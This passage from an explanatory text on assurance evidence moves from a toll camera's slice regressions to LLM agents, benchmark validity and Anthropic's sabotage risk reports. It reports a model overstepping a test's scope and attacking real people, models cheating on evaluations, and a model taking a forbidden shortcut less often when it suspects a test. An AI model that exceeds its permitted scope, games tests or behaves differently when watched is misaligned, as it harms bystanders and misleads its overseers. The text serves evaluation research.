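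A component's uncertainty estimates can also deteriorate. In the first six months of Kopanitsa's intensive-care system, the ranking score barely changed, from 0.82 to 0.81, but the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. This slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and lower when they are too extreme. Staff who relied on the predicted percentages would have had worse information well before anyone could see the problem in the ranking score.

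Correct answers settle such questions, but for the four clinical systems they arrived between a day and eight weeks late. Waiting for incident reports is probably not enough either. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* notes that people seldom report problems with medical devices, and suggests that radiologists reread a random selection of the X-rays that the software calls normal. But random checks find rare errors slowly. If the factory's classifier misses 50 cracks a month, about one passed part in 2,000 is cracked, so inspectors who recheck 200 passed parts a week would find one roughly every ten weeks. They would find missed cracks sooner if they also rechecked the parts that the classifier nearly rejected.

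Each signal needs a link to the claim it could undermine. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with a threshold attached to a claim. In its simulated example, a detector found 2,334 of 2,440 traffic cones in testing, or 95.7%. If it then missed ten cones in a row on the road, adding them to the total would lower the rate only to 95.3%. The method instead reduces confidence in the claim as soon as an indicator crosses its threshold. This is a sensible way to raise an alarm, but the new confidence figure is no longer an ordinary estimate of the detection rate.

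### A better average and a worse slice

Suppose a roadside camera sorts vehicles into toll classes, and clerks check the images it classifies with the lowest confidence. Retraining raises its accuracy on 10,000 test images from 78% to 82%.

| Slice | Images | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vans in clear weather | 2,000 | 90% | 80% |
| Other vehicles in clear weather | 6,000 | 80% | 85% |
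| All vehicles in fog | 2,000 | 60% | 75% |
| All images | 10,000 | 78% | 82% |

The drop for vans is far too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error on 2,000 images is less than two points. The team follows the links from the model to every claim that depends on it.

| Claim | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| At least 75% of all vehicles are classified correctly | Supported, at 82% |
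| At least 85% of vans in clear weather are classified correctly | Fails, at 80% |
| At least 55% of vehicles in fog are classified correctly | Supported, at 75% |
| Fog is the only weak area that needs its own argument | Fails, because vans are now a weak area |
| Clerks catch at least half of the camera's errors | Unsupported until the team repeats the trial |
| The camera answers within one second | Unsupported until the team repeats the timing test |
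| The toll classes match the published prices | Unaffected |
| Drivers receive the right bill often enough | Unsupported, because it depends on the claims above |

The claim about clerks is easy to overlook. If the new model is confidently wrong about vans, it will not send them to a clerk, and the old trial can't show whether this happens. The team also has to score every recorded attribute again, because other weak areas may have appeared.

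Even the slice scores don't show every change. If the new model misclassifies 300 vans that the old one got right and corrects 100 others, the score reflects only the net loss of 200. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no single signal that predicts which of the old version's correct answers a new language model will get wrong, so the team has to run both models on the same images to find these errors.

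If the developers repair the weakness with vans, they produce a third model, and the team must repeat every test that depends on the model. The team also needs new images of vans, because the developers have already learned from the old ones. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, propose a strict rule for the final decision. Before testing, the team chooses the slices and sets how much worse the new model may be on each. It then compares both models on fresh data and keeps the old one unless the results show that every slice is within its limit.

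A weaker rule allows the new model to be released unless the tests detect significant harm. In simulations with 32 slices of 512 examples each, the new model performed slightly worse on one slice than that slice's limit allowed. The weaker rule allowed its release in 99.7% of trials and the strict rule in 2.6%. When the simulated team tested 100 harmful models on the same data without correcting for the number of attempts, at least one passed in 97.5% of trials.

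The strict rule needs a lot of data. For the three toll slices, suppose the limit is a drop of two points and the acceptable risk of a wrong release is 5%. Under Zhang and colleagues' simplest formula, a new model exactly as good as the old one needs about 64,000 images per slice to have a 90% chance of passing. A more efficient test would need roughly 3,000 if one model is right and the other wrong on a tenth of the images. In their experiments on images of digits, they kept the old model every time under this rule because they had too little data. If the team retrained the model because it had started to fail, keeping the old version doesn't solve the problem, and the operator may have to restrict its use until a replacement passes.

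### Lowering the claim to fit the evidence

Changing "at least 85% of vans" to "at least 80%" would be the quickest way to repair the toll argument. The argument about vans would look complete again, but the camera would still misclassify twice as many vans as before.

Lowering a claim is sometimes right. If clerks take over the classification of all vans, the team can remove vans from the claim about the camera, because the camera no longer decides what van drivers pay. A reviewer should therefore ask what changed in operation when the claim was reworded, because rewording alone only hides the failure.

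The best protection is to record a reason for each threshold that is independent of the test results. If a threshold of 85% is based on the number of wrong bills that the toll office can correct, the developers need the toll office's agreement to change it. The team should also keep the old wording, with the date of the change and the results known at the time. A reviewer can then see whether thresholds tend to fall just after failed tests.

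In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can agree on changes with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance by submitting a predetermined change control plan with its device. According to the Federal Register (2024), the plan should describe the intended modifications, how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and what their impact will be. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan with the device, the manufacturer can make those modifications without a new submission for each one. Agreeing on the tests in advance makes it harder to choose a convenient threshold once the results are known. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

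Small losses in accuracy can add up over several releases. If the team allows each new toll model to be two points less accurate on vans than the last, accuracy can fall from 90% to 88%, 86% and then 84%, even though every release passes its comparison with the previous model. The third release fails the original requirement of 85%, so the team has to test each new model against that requirement as well as against the previous model.

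## Applying the method to general-purpose models

The toll camera has one task and a short list of right answers. A large language model can write a program, summarise a contract or plan a holiday, and its developer trains it before knowing what most people will ask it to do. Many of these models now work as agents, which take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The steps that worked for the sorting machine still help when somebody describes a particular use, but most need changes.

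### Which steps survive

Suppose a mobile phone company wants an agent to handle customer support. The model's developer can't list every condition under which the model will be used, but the company can describe the conditions of its own deployment. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) defines a deployment by the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions, and the environment, which includes the users and the mix of tasks. Changing any of these may change what the agent does.

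This description can serve as the operational design domain. A camera's domain limits its inputs, but an agent's domain must also limit what the agent can reach. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had switched on internet access, as they normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

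Attributes carry over more easily. The company can tag each conversation with the customer's language or the type of fault. But some attributes appear only during a run, because the agent's actions determine what it sees next. One rule in Huang's example forbids the agent from restoring a phone line once a record has shown that the line's contract has ended. If the agent never opens that record, the run doesn't test the rule. The company should count the runs that test each rule, much as the car's team counted its sunrise images.

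The company can base representative tests on past support calls, though customers may write differently to a machine. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such sample of everything the public will ask for. UK AISI acknowledges that its sabotage tests cover only a limited number of scenarios.

Correct answers are harder to define, because an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. Huang examined 456 published runs from the telecom part of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers. The benchmark passed 225 of the runs, but a program that checked every action against written rules flagged 160 of those 225. In one published run, the agent read that a line's contract had ended but restored the line anyway, and the benchmark counted the run as a success.

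The company can measure its operational profile from its own calls and reweight the results by type of request. It should expect the profile to change, because a failure can lead users to send more of the inputs that cause it. If one customer finds a wording that gets an undeserved refund, others will copy it, and an extremely rare input may become common within a week.

### What a benchmark score measures

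People mostly compare general-purpose models by their scores on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the property it is named after. The factory's photographs with chalk rings would not be a valid test of crack detection, since a classifier could score well by finding chalk. Construct validity is harder to establish for benchmarks of "reasoning" or "safety", because people disagree about what those words mean.

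In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found weaknesses in the definitions of the abilities being tested, the choice of tasks and the scoring of answers. Only about 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. The sample covers published research, so the findings are weaker evidence about the private tests companies run on their own products.

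The coding benchmark SWE-bench takes real faults from public software projects and accepts a model's repair if automated tests pass. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) cites a study in which active maintainers of such projects reviewed 296 repairs written by AI. They would have accepted the repairs at a rate about 24 percentage points below the automated score. SWE-bench therefore measures the ability to pass the tests, which is related to writing acceptable code but easier.

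Cheating widens this gap. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that it occurred in all the institute's capability evaluations. A model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the task or the test environment. How much this matters depends on the claim. An inflated capability score errs on the safe side if the developer is arguing that a model is too weak to be dangerous, but it lends false support to the phone company's argument that the model is good enough to use.

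Benchmark contamination also inflates scores, and it is hard to prevent when the questions and answers are on the web. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, partly for this reason. It found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original human repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. This proves that the models had been exposed to material from those tasks, but it doesn't measure how much the exposure raised each model's score. The phone company can avoid most of the problem by writing test conversations from its own recent calls and keeping them private.

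A test of a model's conduct can be contaminated even if the model has not memorised any answers. For example, a developer might train the model until it passes that particular test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, has a section on "contamination or 'Goodharting'". Goodharting refers to a measure becoming uninformative once people optimise for it.

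### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a classifier that sorts metal parts, a language model can notice that a test scenario looks artificial and take this into account. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model follows its intended goals.

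The figure limits what good results can establish, although it does not show that the model was convinced it was being tested, that it acted differently as a result, or that it would behave badly in real use. If 1,000 independent runs showed no bad behaviour, the usual calculation would put the failure rate below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But if the model considered the possibility of a test in 96% of those runs, only 40 show what it does when the idea does not arise, and 40 runs without bad behaviour give an upper bound of about 7%. How much this matters depends on how often the model considers the same possibility in real use. If it also does so in 96% of real jobs, the tests resemble real use in this respect.

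Anthropic's own figure for the same model is narrower, counting only audit transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. An investigator examines the network's internal activity during each transcript, and a judge decides whether the transcript counts. The figure was 43%, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't correct the test results for evaluation awareness.

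One way to estimate the effect is to change the cue but keep the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut. Fable 5.2, which is the same model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, took it in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line may also work as a reminder to behave well. Still, a tester who saw only the 7% would have underestimated the rate without the line by a factor of almost five.

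Recognition can also make behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, which seems right because the people in the July incident were real.

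Newer models behaved better in such tests, but the reason is unclear. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), UK AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether training improved the models or the models noticed the evaluation. An assurance argument should therefore include a separate claim, with its own evidence, that the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) provides some of this evidence. Itیtests models on simulated work as research assistants in an AI company, looks for sabotage of safety research, and separately examines how well the models can tell an evaluation from real deployment.

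### From a risk rating to its evidence

In 2024, proposals such as *Safety case template for frontier AI* could rest on the argument that a model was unable to do serious harm. Developers have since had to argue about what capable models are inclined to do. Anthropic published an early attempt at such an argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

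Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) is the first under a new version of the company's safety policy. One of its main claims is that the risk from sabotage is "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means a model with access to an organisation's systems tampering with those systems, or with the organisation's decisions, in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The report concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6 and supports its claim about sabotage with four claims about that model.

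| Subject of the claim | Evidence listed under it |
|---|---|
| Prior expectations: dangerous goals were unlikely from the start | Experience with earlier models; the incentives in training; the difficulty of producing a subtly misaligned model |
| Alignment assessment: the model has no dangerous, coherent goals | Tests before release; an argument that contamination is not a significant problem |
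| Integrity of the assessment: the model could not have undermined it | Unreliability on complex tasks; checks on test awareness and realism; tests of sabotage and hidden messages; exercises on deliberately misaligned models |
| Limited abilities: the model can do little hidden reasoning or long independent work | Tests of reasoning and of long software tasks |

The rating depends on test results mainly through the second row. Anthropic rates the risk as very low partly because it believes that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goals, a belief based partly on pre-release tests that found none. Those tests are evidence for this only if the claim in the third row is true, and that claim would be false if the model behaved well because it recognised the tests. The fourth row offers some protection in that case, but its evidence becomes outdated as models improve. The rating also depends on the company's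 security and monitoring, which would need their own evidence.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) rearranges the argument into eight claims, none of which is that models have limited ability to act independently. The third claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment across most situations is "very unlikely". Anthropic gives four lines of support for this claim and rates each as making such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

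Several moderate reasons can justify a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment, and two pieces of evidence each divide the odds by five. Together they reduce the chance to about 1%. If both would be wrong for the same reason, they count as one piece of evidence, and the chance falls only to about 5%. The August report relies on experience with earlier models as well as on the current alignment assessment. Much of that experience presumably came from similar tests, so a reviewer should ask how far both could be weakened by models recognizing that they are being tested. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may do this more often than it believes.

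By September, the rating had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had increased the company's uncertainty. Developers should revise an assurance argument in this way when they find unfavourable evidence, and leave the old rating visible beside the new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating "as set out in our August 2026 Risk Report". Since Opus 5.5 is a new model, a reviewer needs to check which parts of the August argument rest on tests of older models.

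An assessment of risk as "low" is also hard to test because it comes with no failure rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that such assessments are "ultimately a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold for biological risk, but tentatively agrees that the risk from misalignment remains low. The complaint is similar to the one about quality standards without thresholds, but it is harder to answer here because nobody can count catastrophes in a test set.

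Outside review can make an assessment somewhat more independent. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment part of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They could examine the reasoning but had no separate evidence to check the test results against.

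According to Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires rigorous evaluations, methods that minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and safety margins for uncertainty. A margin for a model recognising that it is being tested would have to be based on an estimate of how much this recognition changes its behaviour, which cheema wants Anthropic to publish.

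### A ledger for evidence about agents

The phone company's task is more manageable than Anthropic's, but its evidence comes from several tools that check different things. In October 2026, Huang proposed an assurance ledger that records the scope of each piece of evidence. Each entry lists the deployment, the requirement, the condition under which a run exercises that requirement, and the standard for accepting it.

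The evidence can support four types of claim. An exact claim covers every possible run of a deployment. A claim about a test suite covers only the runs in that suite. A risk bound covers runs drawn from a stated distribution, and a descriptive claim covers only what was observed using a method. The ledger lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. The table applies this scheme to three requirements based on Huang's examples.

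| Requirement | Evidence | What the evidence covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent never restores a line after a record has shown an ended contract, in a system that blocks such calls | The blocking rule | Every run of that system | Established |
| The agent follows the same rule in a system without the block | A rule checker, which finds a violation | The 456 published runs | Addressed but not established |
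| Nobody has selected true facts in order to mislead the agent | None | Nothing | Unaddressed |

The first entry holds only if every relevant call goes through the block. It also concerns what the record shows, so if the record is out of date, the agent may restore a line whose contract has ended. Huang proves a general limit of this kind: if two runs look identical to a checker but only one satisfies the requirement, no checker with that view can judge both correctly.

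Huang added the checking methods one at a time. The benchmark's verdict and the rule checker together flagged 391 of the 456 runs. A check on whether the facts the agent had seen still supported its actions raised this to 401, and a monitor trained to predict failures raised it to 407. In one run, the agent read twice that a customer had data left, said so, and then sold the customer a top-up that made sense only if the data had run out. The monitor and the benchmark agreed on 161 failures, compared with about 93 expected by chance. Because both used the same labels, Huang counts them as one source of evidence. Huang also does not treat the 49 unflagged runs as evidence of compliance.

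The ledger resembles the conceptual model for the car's images. Counting the runs that exercise a rule serves the same purpose as counting the images for a condition, and both records let people find claims that lack evidence. The ledger's middle status improves on the car's model, where even an irrelevant result takes a claim off the unsupported list.

The car's model has stricter requirements for documenting where attributes come from, since every tag needs a method and a confidence grade. Huang's method has a similar weak point because software has to reconstruct an agent's reasons from its text. Huang lists the accuracy of this reconstruction as an assumption wherever a result depends on it.

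The car's team can also run a new detector on its old images, because the images do not depend on the detector. An agent's runs come from one particular agent, so when the model changes, the company can keep the test tasks but has to generate and check all the runs again.

A full ledger, like any other store of records, can still be misleading. DEMM-Bench (Solozobov, June 2026) measures this risk for the records that agents leave. Its motivating case is a 2025 incident in which Antigravity, a coding tool, reportedly wiped a drive. Someone investigating such an accident has to establish who acted, with what authority and under which policy, and even a long log may not contain that information.

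The benchmark has 64 synthetic cases from eight kinds of record, with information removed or damaged in known ways. A simple check that accepts a case whenever an activity log is present overstates what the evidence supports in 75% of cases. The equivalent check for a ledger (here a record of events, not Huang's table of claims) does so in 50%. A scorer that looks for each required fact does so in none.

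That last result is weak evidence for the scorer, since one that always answered "insufficient" would never claim too much either. The scorer's mean accuracy was 56.25%. Solozobov also designed the cases, the labels and the approach behind the scorer. The results give good reason not to rely on the mere presence of a log, but they don't show how often real companies' records fall short. The phone company could check its own records by asking someone outside the project to reconstruct the authority for each decision in ten past conversations.

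### Narrow claims and general claims

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act through robots, limits every claim of trustworthiness to one configuration, set of tasks, environment and body of evidence, among other things. On this view, the phone company can show that one version of a general-purpose model, with one prompt and one set of tools, handles its customers' requests well enough, though nobody can show that the model is reliable at everything. The company can sample real calls, state a failure rate and block a few forbidden actions outright.

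The opposing view is that giving a model a narrow task does not limit its behavior to that task. UK AISI's test in July had a well-defined goal and a simulated target, but Mythos 5 acted against people outside the test. A ledger contains only requirements that somebody thought of, and few support teams would have included one against attacking strangers. Claims about a narrow task also become outdated quickly. METR's (2026) summary appeared with the release of Mythos 5.2 on November 9, but its observations are dated September 23 and tied to an early snapshot. A company that rents a model may not know when its supplier changes it.

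Narrow claims are also not enough for every decision. Anthropic has to decide whether to release a model before most of its deployments exist, so its February report assesses the company's activities as a whole. Separate claims about phone companies and hospitals, even combined, would not cover a user nobody had planned for.

Narrow claims seem attainable when the requirement concerns recorded actions, the company can sample its own users, and the version stays fixed long enough to test. The company can reduce the risk of harm outside the task by limiting what the agent can reach, for example by giving it no internet access. For the remaining risk, the company relies on the developer's general claim, which it can't verify. It should therefore record that claim as an assumption in its own argument and reopen the argument when the developer's rating changes, as Anthropic's did in 2026.
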